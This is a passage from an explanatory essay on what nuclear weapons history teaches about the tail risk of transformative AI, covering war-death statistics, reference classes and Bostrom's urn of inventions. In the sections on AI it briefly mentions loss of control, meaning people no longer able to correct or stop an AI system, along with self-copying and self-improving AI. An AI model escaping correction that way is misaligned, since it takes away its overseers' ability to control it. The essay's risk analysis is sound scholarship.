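# What nuclear weapons can teach about the tail risk of transformative AI

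## How the atomic bomb changed the worst case

Nuclear weapons get their energy from the nuclei of atoms rather than from chemical reactions, as ordinary explosives do. The United States exploded the first one in July 1945 and used two against Japanese cities the following month. Within 25 years, the United States and the Soviet Union had built enough to kill many times more people in a single war than any earlier war had. Nothing that happened before 1945 had shown that destruction on this scale was possible.

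People who worry about transformative AI (AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did) often cite the atomic bomb as a precedent. They reason that if one new technology could make an unprecedented catastrophe possible, another might too. The bomb raised the scale of possible disaster in stages, though, and the increase in 1945 was smaller than people tend to remember.

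### From fission to the missile arsenals

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that uranium nuclei split into large pieces when neutrons strike them. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory of this process, fission, within weeks. A splitting nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If each fission causes more than one other, the reaction grows exponentially, and a few kilograms of metal can destroy a city.

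All five major powers of the Second World War tried to build an atomic bomb, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), a history written for people developing technologies such as AI. Only the United States succeeded before the war ended. At its peak, the American Manhattan Project employed about one in a thousand Americans. Its managers pursued two bomb materials at once. One was uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium and takes enormous labour to separate from the rest. The other was plutonium, which nuclear reactors produce from the common form of uranium.

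The first explosion was the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, in the New Mexico desert. The US government long put its yield, the energy it released, at 21 kilotons, meaning the equivalent of 21,000 tons of TNT. Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, reanalysed glassy debris from the site and raised the figure to 24.8 kilotons, give or take 2. Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026), in *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, used a different method and obtained only 9.1 kilotons, but they note that this roughly matches the share released by the plutonium core alone, and they still treat 21 as the established total. The device held about 6 kilograms of plutonium. At the 18.2 kilotons per kilogram that Selby and colleagues use, complete fission would have released about 109 kilotons, so on any of these figures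 at most a quarter of the plutonium split.

On 6 August an American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb of about 13 kilotons on Hiroshima. Ord gives 70,000 immediate deaths, 140,000 within five months and 200,000 within five years. The plutonium bomb that struck Nagasaki three days later was stronger, at about 21 kilotons, but hills sheltered part of the city and it killed about 60% as many people.

These numbers were still within the range of what people had already done with conventional explosives and fire. The raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed about 100,000 people in a day, and Ord's totals for conventional area bombing across six countries come to about 1.7 million civilian deaths. *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table republished by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP, estimates that the United States owned six atomic bombs at the end of 1945. Six more attacks as deadly as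 Hiroshima would have killed about 840,000 people within five months, roughly half the toll of the conventional bombing. The difference was that one aircraft with one bomb had done as much damage as a fleet, and the factories were still making more bombs.

The American monopoly lasted four years. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, had given Moscow detailed knowledge of the plutonium bomb, and on 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a device of about 22 kilotons. By then the American stockpile had grown to more than two hundred weapons.

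A larger change came on 1 November 1952, when the United States tested its first full-scale thermonuclear device. In a thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion compresses and heats forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse, which releases far more energy. The 1952 device yielded about 10.4 megatons (a megaton is a thousand kilotons), some 800 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Fission bombs are hard to build beyond a certain size because the designer must keep a large amount of material from starting its chain reaction too early. Thermonuclear designs largely avoid this limit, and in 1961 the Soviet Union tested one of about 50 megatons.

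The remaining obstacle was delivery, because bombers need hours to cross an ocean and defenders can shoot them down. In 1957 the Soviet Union flew the first intercontinental ballistic missile, which could carry a warhead to another continent in about half an hour. During the 1960s the Soviet Union and the United States each deployed hundreds of these missiles and put others on submarines. Missile warheads were smaller than the giant test devices, commonly around a megaton or less, but there were many of them.

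| Year | Step | Yield (kilotons) | US warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Trinity; Hiroshima; Nagasaki | 21–25; 13; 21 | 6 | 0 |
| 1949 | First Soviet test | about 22 | 235 | 1 |
| 1952 | First US thermonuclear test | about 10,400 | 1,005 | 50 |
| 1960 | First US missile submarine on patrol | about 600 per missile | 20,434 | 1,605 |
| 1967 | Peak of the US stockpile | about 1,000 per land-based Minuteman missile | 31,255 | 6,129 (in 1965) |

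The American peak of 31,255 warheads is an official figure from the US Department of Energy (2024). The other counts come from the CNDP India table and are approximate; its American estimate for 1965 is a few hundred warheads above the official peak. Soviet production went on much longer. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimate that the world total peaked in 1986 at more than 70,000 warheads, and that the nuclear powers have built over 125,000 since 1945. Those countries have dismantled most of these warheads. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 12,187 in 2026, about 9,745 of them in stockpiles for potential use, according to AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn*.

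### Worst case and record

The *worst case* is the largest death toll that existing technology makes physically possible, whether or not it has ever happened. The *record* is the documented history of deaths from wars and disasters. Over those two decades, the worst case rose with every row of the table, but the record hardly changed because no state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki.

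Historians usually estimate that the Second World War, the deadliest war on record, killed 60 to 85 million people. In 2022, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion, mostly through famine after smoke from burning cities cooled the climate. That estimate depends on a chain of models, each of which is open to dispute, but a toll one tenth as large would still be about six times that of the Second World War.

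The worst case can also go down. It depends on what exists and what people could do with it, so disarmament can lower it. A government that scraps its warheads makes a larger catastrophe impossible without changing the mortality statistics. More troublingly, a government can also build warheads, and so make a larger catastrophe possible, without changing those statistics.

*Tail risk* is the risk from rare outcomes far larger than the typical one. War is the standard example. Most wars kill thousands of people, but a few have killed tens of millions, and those few account for a large share of all war deaths. Statisticians call this pattern a heavy tail. The average year is a poor guide to such risks because they depend on how large the rarest outcomes can be, and data on those outcomes are the scarcest.

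To estimate a tail, forecasters usually begin with a *reference class*, a set of past cases they consider similar to the one they are forecasting. Someone in 1938 who wanted to know how bad the next war could be would reasonably have looked at previous wars. Those wars would have given an answer of roughly the right order of magnitude for the war that began in 1939, but they would have been useless for the war that became possible in the 1960s, because none of them had involved nuclear weapons. With AI, choosing the reference class is already a problem, because a forecaster who compares AI to nuclear weapons will get a very different answer from one who compares it to electricity.

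### A popular comparison, mostly about policy

People now commonly compare AI to nuclear weapons. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. American officials have preferred to compare AI development to the Manhattan Project. A commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in its 2024 report, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (both cited in Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

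By the late summer of 2026, commentators were treating the analogy as common knowledge. Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, published on 23 August, called it the most obvious historical analogy and feared that even an AI disaster like Hiroshima would fail to bring governments together. Gibbons, writing on 29 September, found it "ubiquitous" and thought it was leading American policy astray. On 3 October the historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, objected that the comparison is consoling, since the nuclear arms race is a story in which people managed the danger and the West won. He observed that people talk about the Manhattan Project and rather less about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. This is an essayist's impression and nobody has counted, but it fits the examples from Washington, where "Manhattan Project" stands for speed and national effort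 and the death toll is left out.

Scholars have used the precedent with more care, and largely for advice on policy. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and sorted them into four areas:

- The early years of a transformative technology, including the failure of the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control.
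- International security and strategy, where some writers adapt nuclear deterrence to rivalry over AI.
- International institutions and agreements, with much debate over whether AI needs a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.
- Domestic safety regulation, such as liability rules and incident reporting borrowed from the nuclear power industry.

Hatz excluded works that made no recommendation for governing AI or reducing its risks, so the review cannot show what share of all nuclear comparisons concern governance. It does show how large and varied the governance literature has become, and how its contributors want to use the nuclear precedent. Critics often object that AI and nuclear technology are too different for the comparison to be instructive. Hatz replies that many uses of the analogy do not need close similarity. Nuclear history supplies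 a vocabulary for strategic rivalry and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It can also teach by contrast. For example, if inspectors can track uranium but would struggle to track software, policymakers can learn from that difference.

Ord, whose study is among the 43, also advises making only modest use of the history. Governments built the atomic bomb as a weapon during a total war, whereas companies may lead the development of AI in peacetime. Even if the circumstances were closely repeated, events could turn out differently. Ord therefore recommends reading the history as an account of someone else's journey in a nearby land, which is useful for its hints about dangers but of little use as a map.

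Differences between nuclear weapons and AI can undermine an inference about risk more easily than a policy lesson. The bomb is evidence about how many people AI could kill only if AI shares the feature of nuclear weapons that changed the worst case. A difference in that feature weakens the inference, even if it would enrich a policy lesson. Other differences may not matter at all. Setting out the argument in steps helps because an objection can defeat one step without affecting the others.

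1. **The record did not contain the new worst case.** No war or disaster before 1945 had killed people on the scale that nuclear arsenals later made possible. The section on fitting war deaths asks whether statistics drawn from earlier wars could have given warning anyway.

2. **One technology created it.** The sections on what physicists foresaw and on effects discovered after deployment examine how much of the danger people could work out without any precedent. The section on eighty-one years without nuclear war takes up the awkward fact that this worst case has never happened.

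3. **AI may be another such technology.** Most of the disagreement is here. Three sections take the places where the analogy is most often said to fail: AI systems may act on their own, they spread more easily than warheads, and their abilities may grow gradually where the bomb arrived at a stroke. A fourth considers the rival view that AI belongs with electricity and other general-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy.

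4. **So the record of past disasters does not bound AI catastrophe.** The section on what one precedent can prove tests this inference, and the section on moving from the precedent to a probability works out what it is worth to a forecaster. The conclusion is narrower than it may sound. Someone who accepts all four steps has lost a ceiling on how bad things could get, and has so far learned nothing about how likely they are to get that bad.

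## Fitting war deaths when the worst case moves

Engineers who design a dam to withstand a thousand-year flood rarely have more than about a century of river records, so they fit a curve to the largest known floods and extend it to floods larger than any on record. Statisticians have treated wars the same way since the 1940s. A statistician before 1945 could therefore have estimated the probability of a war far deadlier than any before it. That estimate would have been reliable only if the curve still held after someone invented a new weapon.

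### The power law of war sizes

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and pacifist, found that the death tolls of wars follow a *power law*. In a power law, the probability density at size x is proportional to x^-a, where the exponent a is a number greater than 1. The pattern usually begins at some minimum size, xmin. Above that minimum, the chance that an event is larger than x is

P(X > x) = (x/xmin)^-(a-1)

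Each tenfold increase in size divides this chance by the same factor, whether from ten thousand deaths to a hundred thousand or from ten million to a hundred million. Few everyday quantities behave like this. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) imagines that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as today. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

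Clauset tested Richardson's idea on 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. The data come from the Correlates of War project, an academic catalogue that counts battle deaths and leaves out civilians. A power law fitted the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, with a best-fitting exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07. The starting dates looked random, with a new war every 1.91 years on average and no clear sign that the rate had changed.

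The catalogue lists 16,634,907 battle deaths for the Second World War, about 2,356 times the minimum. Raising 2,356 to the power of -0.53 gives 0.016, so about 1.6% of large wars, or 1 in 61, should reach that size. One of the 51 large wars did. A billion battle deaths is about 141,600 times the minimum, and the same calculation gives 0.0019, or about 1 in 540. On this curve, a war sixty times as deadly as the Second World War is only about nine times less likely. The curve assigns a probability to a billion battle deaths even though no war has come anywhere near that toll.

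These are chances per large war. Allowing for how often wars start, Clauset puts the probability of at least one war as large as the Second World War at 43% per century. Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* gives his median waiting time for a war with a billion deaths as 1,339 years, with a range from about 400 to 11,000, though Clauset warned readers not to take this as a prediction. Recorded history is longer than the median wait but contains no such war, so the process that produced the wars of the past two centuries cannot have been running unchanged for much longer.

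Before 1945, a curve like this could have given warning in a formal sense, because it assigns some probability to every toll, however large. But it could not have shown when a given toll became possible. In 1823 the world held only about 1.1 billion people and armies fought with muskets, so a war with a billion battle deaths was out of the question. By the late 1960s, the superpowers had enough warheads to make deaths on that scale conceivable. The formula puts the chance of a toll that large at 1 in 540 in both years, because its only inputs are the exponent and the minimum, neither of which reflects what weapons exist.

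The result also depends heavily on the choice of curve. Other heavy-tailed curves, such as the lognormal, fit the same wars about as well but fall faster beyond the largest war in the data. *Can a war cause human extinction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses past war deaths to estimate the annual probability of extinction through war, and its preferred estimate is 6.36 × 10^-14, or about 1 in 16 trillion. Extending Clauset's power law to 8 billion deaths gives about 1 in 5,700 a year. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than two billion, though both are based on the history of war. One reader of the post objected to the smaller figure because a nuclear-armed state was then fighting NATO-backed Ukraine. This is the right kind of objection because it brings in facts that a list of past death tolls doesn't contain.

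### Putting a ceiling on the death toll

A power law with an exponent below 2 has an infinite mean. In practice, the average death toll keeps rising as more wars are counted, because eventually one war kills more people than most of the earlier ones combined. The actual mean can't be infinite, since no war can kill more people than are alive.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, built this limit into their estimate. They collected 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. The tolls include civilians, and a few of the entries are mass killings by dictatorships. Many of the figures are rough. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, for example, run from 8 million to 36 million. They scaled each toll to the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion. The roughly 73 million deaths they count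 for the Second World War become about 228 million. The toll from the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period, which may have killed 19% of everyone alive, becomes about 1.35 billion.

The standard tools for extreme events work best on quantities without an upper limit, so Cirillo and Taleb stretched the scale until the limit disappeared. If L is the lowest toll under study, H is the world population and y is a war's scaled toll, they replaced y with

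z = L - H × ln((H - y)/(H - L))

This barely changes the toll of most wars. The Second World War's goes from 228 million to about 231 million. But as a toll approaches the whole population, the stretched value grows without limit. Half of humanity, 3.6 billion, becomes about 5 billion, and 99% becomes about 33 billion. Cirillo and Taleb call the distribution of these stretched values the *dual* distribution.

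Cirillo and Taleb fitted the dual distribution using *peaks over threshold*, a method from extreme-value theory, the statistics of rare, large events. The statistician sets a high threshold and studies only how far events exceed it. If the threshold is high enough, then for a wide range of underlying distributions those excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, whose shape parameter sets how heavy the tail is. Above a threshold of 145,000 scaled deaths, they estimated this parameter at 1.59, which corresponds to a power-law exponent of about 1.63. That is close to Clauset's figure, although the two datasets count different deaths over very different periods.

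The last step was to undo the stretching and calculate the mean, which was now finite. Cirillo and Taleb call it the *shadow mean*. For conflicts above the threshold, it was 36.9 million deaths, while the plain average of the same conflicts was 17.7 million. With other thresholds, the shadow mean was between 1.85 and 2.88 times the plain average. The shadow mean is higher because the largest possible wars contribute much of the true mean, and a sample of a few hundred conflicts is unlikely to include enough of them.

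Poor data threaten this result less than one might expect. Cirillo and Taleb drew 100,000 samples with up to a tenth of the larger conflicts missing, and in over 99% of them the tail was still heavy enough to imply an infinite mean if there were no ceiling on deaths. Errors in individual death tolls, even that of the Second World War, barely changed the shape parameter.

The ceiling itself is more of a problem, because H is the number of people alive, which can be higher than the worst case. A Roman army could not have killed the population of Australia. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that people have only now gained the technology and connections for deaths to reach H, but their calculation uses the same ceiling for every century.

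Small changes to H make little difference; raising it to 9 billion lifts the shadow mean only to 40.4 million. But lowering H to a fifth of humanity, with the fitted shape and scale unchanged, cuts the shadow mean by almost half. If the weapons of 1900 could have killed at most a fifth of the world's people and the weapons of 1970 nearly all of them, then on this rough calculation the expected toll of a large war almost doubled between those years.

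### Which parts of war the bomb changed

That calculation assumes that only the ceiling changed, which may be wrong. A war's final size also depends on how it begins and grows. Nuclear weapons raised the ceiling and made killing much faster, but they may have had less effect on how often states go to war or how a small war turns into a large one.

Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) studied how wars grow in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, using yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. They found that large wars usually become large by escalating, rather than by starting with intense fighting or lasting unusually long. Each further year of war carries about a 10% risk that annual deaths will roughly double and a 1% risk that they will rise tenfold or more. Very large civil wars tend to become less intense, perhaps because a single country runs short of soldiers and money,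 but large wars between states show no such tendency.

Too few interstate wars had yearly death figures to build a separate model, so Clauset and colleagues adapted one from civil wars. They multiplied the first year's deaths by 20, then let each year's total grow or shrink by a factor drawn at random from the historical ones. This produced slightly too few of the largest wars. When they drew two factors for each year instead of one, the simulated wars matched the real ones closely. In the model, faster escalation is enough to make the largest wars more common, even if each step up is no larger.

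This is suggestive for nuclear weapons, but speeding up the model would not make it describe a nuclear war. Yearly escalation in past wars required governments to conscript soldiers, build factories and persuade the public. A state with missiles on alert has done that work in advance, and most of the deaths from blast and fire could come on the first day. Those deaths would be part of the first year's toll, which the model does not explain because Clauset and colleagues take it from past wars.

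Nuclear weapons may also have made war between great powers rarer by making leaders more cautious. If so, they lowered the chance of a large war while raising the number of people the worst one could kill. A single curve fitted to wars from before and after 1945 mixes these two changes.

### What a peaceful record can show

A process is *stationary* if the rules that generate events stay the same over time. Extreme-value forecasts commonly assume this, as *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) does for weather. If the rules change, the process is *non-stationary*, and forecasts based on old data can be wrong. Climate scientists can test the assumption of stationarity against each new heatwave, but testing it the same way for nuclear war would require a nuclear war.

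A made-up example shows how little we can learn about nuclear war from a record that contains none. The Correlates of War catalogue lists 38 interstate wars since 1946, none of which involved nuclear weapons. Suppose each had a 2% chance of becoming a nuclear war deadlier than the Second World War. The probability of seeing no nuclear war in 38 tries would be 0.98^38, or 46%, so the actual record would not be surprising. Yet Clauset's curve, which doesn't account for this danger, gives the average interstate war only about a 0.9% chance of reaching the size of the Second World War. The added 2% would more than triple that chance. The true figure varies greatly from war to war, and the section on eighty-one years without nuclear war covers how to estimate the annual probability of one. We also can't learn from 38 conventional wars how many people a nuclear war would kill.

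Even for conventional wars, decades of relative peace are weaker evidence of a lasting change than they seem. Clauset counted as large any war with at least 26,625 battle deaths, the top quarter of the catalogue. Ten began between 1914 and 1939, about one every 2.7 years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, about one every 12.8 years. Many scholars call the years since 1945 the "long peace". Yet when Clauset simulated histories with no underlying change, 62% contained a stretch at least as long and as quiet.

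Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, estimates that the long peace would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years, counting from the end of the data in 2003, before a statistician looking only at the dates and sizes of wars could rule out luck by the usual standard. The long peace may still be real, but Clauset claims that any change has been too small to show up clearly in these data.

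Other statisticians have found a change in much the same data. Nils Lid Hjort, writing for the University of Oslo in 2018, searched Clauset's 51 large wars for the date that best divided them and arrived at February 1965, during the Vietnam War. The exponent was 1.45 before that date and 1.93 after it, which means that very large wars became much less likely. The difference had a p-value of 0.007, although Hjort chose the date by looking for the sharpest contrast, and a more general test for change did not reach significance. The survival formula shows how much depends on the choice:

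| Exponent | Wars used | Chance that a large war reaches the battle deaths of the Second World War | Chance that it reaches a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.45 | Hjort, before February 1965 | 1 in 33 | 1 in 210 |
| 1.53 | Clauset, 1823–2003 | 1 in 61 | 1 in 540 |
| 1.60 | Clauset, upper edge of the margin of error | 1 in 105 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 1.93 | Hjort, after February 1965 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 60,000 |

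Hjort's estimate of the chance of a billion deaths is about 110 times smaller than Clauset's earlier one. The smaller estimate is based on 14 wars, the largest of which was far smaller than either world war.

Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, assumed no particular curve and found likely changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the two world wars. They also tried Cirillo and Taleb's transformation, which usually made little difference, probably because no war in their data had killed a large enough share of humanity for the ceiling to matter. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, used a newer catalogue of 252 conventional wars since 1800 and found that such wars began much less often after 1950. They argue that the Correlates of War data make the nineteenth century look too peaceful because they omit wars against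 peoples whom Britain and France did not recognise as states.

Part of the dispute is about whether to divide battle deaths by world population. *Decline of war or end of positive check* (2020) finds little evidence of decline in the raw numbers and more evidence after dividing. Clauset objects that population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline.

The case for some decline in conventional war is stronger than Clauset's result alone suggests, mainly because the newer catalogue covers so many wars that the older one missed. But that decline does not measure the tail risk of nuclear war. Hjort mentions the objection that an atom bomb "will change all equations" and models the data anyway, which is reasonable for the wars in the data.

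### From wars to AI

With AI the difficulty goes further, because the deaths may not come from war. If AI caused a catastrophe through war, for example by making weapons deadlier or leading commanders to escalate faster, the history of how wars start and grow would still be relevant, with the same doubts about its upper end. But people also worry about engineered diseases and about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A curve fitted to wars assumes the process that produced them, in which governments quarrel, mobilise and fight until one or both sides give up. It gives no estimate of the probability of mass death from other causes.

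Someone might reply that heavy tails are almost everywhere, so AI disasters may follow the same pattern. In *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters*, Chatterjee and Chakrabarti (2016) compared deaths in wars with deaths in earthquakes, storms, wildfires and accidents. All of them followed power laws at the upper end, with exponents between about 1.5 and 1.8. This similarity made them suspect related mechanisms.

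They might, but the exponent would give only the shape of the tail. A forecaster would still need to know how often the disasters happen and at what size the pattern begins. Wars and earthquakes have nearly the same exponent, but the dates of past wars can't be used to estimate how often earthquakes strike. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, analyses how sudden jumps in AI systems could lead to heavy-tailed harm, and acknowledges that there is little empirical data on AI risk. Clauset had 51 large wars to fit, whereas there is no comparable list of AI disasters with thousands of deaths each. A forecaster who wants a sample that includes AI's predecessors has to count technologies instead of wars, and the atomic bomb may be the only clear case.

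## What one precedent can and cannot prove

The atomic bomb shows that a new technology can make the worst case far worse than anything in the historical record. But a single case is very weak evidence of how often this happens, so it gives little support to any particular estimate of the chance that AI will do the same, though people often want to use it that way.

### An existence proof

An *existence proof* is a single case that shows something is possible without showing how often it happens. Before July 1945, a well-informed person could still doubt that an atomic bomb would work. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American officer of the war, said, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy. The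 Hiroshima bomb worked by bringing together two inert pieces of metal, each light enough for one person to carry. Nothing in the history of explosives suggested that this could destroy a city.

The bomb shows that a lack of precedent alone does not justify a probability near zero. People often reason that if no technology has yet made destruction on some scale possible, the next one almost certainly won't. That reasoning had worked for thousands of years before it failed with the bomb.

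Evidence other than the absence of past catastrophes can justify dismissing a risk. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) discusses the fear that a particle accelerator could start a process that converts the whole Earth into "strange matter", an exotic form of matter. Physicists consider the chance negligible because they have analysed how such a process would have to work. Similarly, the nuclear precedent does not count against someone who dismisses AI catastrophe because of an argument about what AI systems can physically do, but it is not enough to point out that such a catastrophe has never happened.

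The precedent is also limited as evidence. Nobody has fought a full-scale nuclear war, so there is still no case of a new technology killing a billion people.

### Counting technologies

To get from one case to a frequency, a forecaster has to decide what to count. Suppose that every major technology has the same unknown chance, p, of raising the worst case far above the record. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect when nothing else is known about p. Treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. After n technologies, of which k raised the worst case, weight each value by how well it predicts that result, which is in proportion to p^k × (1-p)^(n-k). The average of the weighted values is the chance that the next technology will do it:

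(k+1)/(n+2)

If the bomb is the one case among 24 major technologies, from farming to the internet, the answer is 2/26, or 7.7%. If it is the one case among three, the answer is 2/5, or 40%. Both lists are defensible. Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons form a natural class of three. RAND, an American research institute, looked for lessons about governing AI in four technologies: nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering.

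| Reference class | Technologies | Cases | Estimate for the next one | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major technologies | 24 | 1 | 7.7% | 1.4–18% |
| RAND's comparisons | 4 | 1 | 33% | 8–66% |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 3 | 1 | 40% | 10–75% |
| The same, counting biological weapons as a second case | 3 | 2 | 60% | 25–90% |

The ranges are wide because one case is consistent with many values of p. They also understate the uncertainty, since each is calculated as if its class were the right one. The choice of class matters much more than Laplace's starting assumption. A common alternative to his formula, (k+½)/(n+1), gives 6% for the class of 24 and 37.5% for the class of three. Under either formula, moving from the larger class to the smaller one multiplies the estimate by more than five.

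By the same arithmetic, the bomb should have changed the minds of people who thought no technology could raise the worst case this far much more than those of people who thought it merely rare. A sceptic might think it equally likely that no technology can ever do this and that some can, with p unknown as before. After 23 technologies without a case, the sceptic would put the chance for the next one at 1 in 625, or 0.16%. If the twenty-fourth is the bomb, it refutes "no technology can" and the estimate rises to 7.7%, almost fifty times higher. Someone who had used Laplace's rule all along would go from 4% to 7.7%.

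Another problem is that people chose the bomb as a comparison after seeing how it turned out. Other technologies once inspired similar fears. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) suggests that aviation may be the next best comparison after nuclear weapons. Between 1920 and 1945, campaigners wanted to put aviation under international control because they thought it could destroy civilisation. Aircraft killed more than a million civilians in the Second World War, but with conventional bombs they came nowhere near ending civilisation, and people who warn about AI rarely mention them.

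Using nuclear weapons to estimate how often feared technologies prove dangerous is like estimating the average height of a crowd by measuring its tallest member. A fair estimate would need a list of technologies that people feared in advance, including those that proved less harmful than feared. But nuclear weapons can still show that such a dangerous technology is possible, even if we chose the example because it was extreme, just as finding one person over two metres tall shows that people can be that tall, even if we went looking for the tallest.

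Even a complete list would not remove the assumption that every technology has the same chance, which is plainly false of printing and the hydrogen bomb. Laplace's rule is meant for situations where we know nothing that distinguishes the next case from the earlier ones, but we know a good deal about AI.

### The features that made the bomb deadly

Philosophers have long tried to say what separates a good analogy from a bad one, with mixed success at best, according to *Analogy*, a chapter from a book on inductive inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes between using an analogy to show that an idea deserves to be taken seriously and using it to show that the idea has a certain degree of probability. It recommends keeping the two apart because it is hard to translate one into the other. The bomb gives people a reason to investigate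 whether AI could make the worst case worse, but not an estimate of how likely that is.

Simply counting similarities is a poor test. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. He had not shown that any of these features produces life. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three requirements for an analogy in science:

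- The two cases must have observable similarities.
- In the known case, those similarities must be causally connected to the outcome.
- The new case must not be known to lack any essential feature of the known one.

Hesse's conditions are too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no cause that linked the twelve properties to this attraction. Paul Bartha's 2010 version allows for such cases. It requires a clear connection, causal or otherwise, between the shared features and the outcome in the known case, and no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the new one.

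Most of the similarities people cite between AI and nuclear technology fail this test as evidence about death tolls. Zaidi and Dafoe list, among others, rapidly developing science, competition between nations and an early fear of catastrophe among elites. The works Hatz reviewed mention civilian and military uses, origins in scientific breakthroughs and strategic importance. Radar also came out of new science, had civilian and military uses and mattered greatly to rival states, but it did not make it possible to kill a billion people.

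Four features of nuclear weapons changed how bad the worst case could be: the energy in the material, the chain reaction that released it, the lack of an effective defence, and governments' demand for warheads.

Plutonium can release about 18 million times as much energy as the same weight of TNT, which made destruction cheap as well as compact. Nielsen calculates that the American B83 bomb cost about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 money, excluding operating costs. At that price, the energy released over Hiroshima would cost about $100,000. An AI model has no such store of energy, so it could kill large numbers of people only through something else, such as a pathogen, a weapon or the failure of systems that people depend on.

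The chain reaction has a closer counterpart in the copying of AI systems. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that digital code can be copied perfectly at no cost and run on all the available hardware. They also expect sufficiently advanced AI to improve itself, which would compound the effect. A bomb blows itself apart before all its plutonium has split, and the supply of computer chips eventually limits how many copies of an AI system can run. The important difference is that each extra fission adds to the explosion, whereas an extra copy of an AI system adds capacity to do work, which may be useful, harmful or neither.

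Defence is harder to compare. During the Cold War, neither superpower could have stopped a large missile attack by the other. Whether people could defend themselves against a disaster involving AI depends on the kind of disaster, and AI may help the defenders too.

Demand mattered because the first few bombs could not have threatened civilisation, and the worst case grew only as governments ordered more. Demand for AI is also very strong, but most buyers want it to do useful work. Growiec and Prettner argue that competition will push people to hand more and more decisions to AI, perhaps most strongly in the armed forces. If so, competition could increase the danger even if no one sets out to buy more destructive power, though less directly than ordering more warheads did.

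The direct analogy fails by Bartha's standard because the energy in fissile material was critical to the outcome and AI has nothing like it. A more modest analogy holds, in which AI matters for what it would help people discover or build, or for what it might do itself with the means available. The risk from discovery depends on how many other things as dangerous as fission remain to be found.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

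Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls but no black one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

In this scheme the atomic bomb was a grey ball, because the plutonium or enriched uranium it needs is hard to make. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead discovered they could cause a nuclear explosion by passing electricity through metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or removed glass and metal from the world. Among millions of people able to destroy a city, a few hundred would probably have done it. Nobody in the early 1930s knew that nuclear explosions would be hard to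 make.

The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from committing serious crimes, there is no reliable way to solve global problems that require cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade, or anything equally bad. As a share of humanity, 15% is more than twice the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic.

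Bostrom describes four ways the world could be vulnerable:

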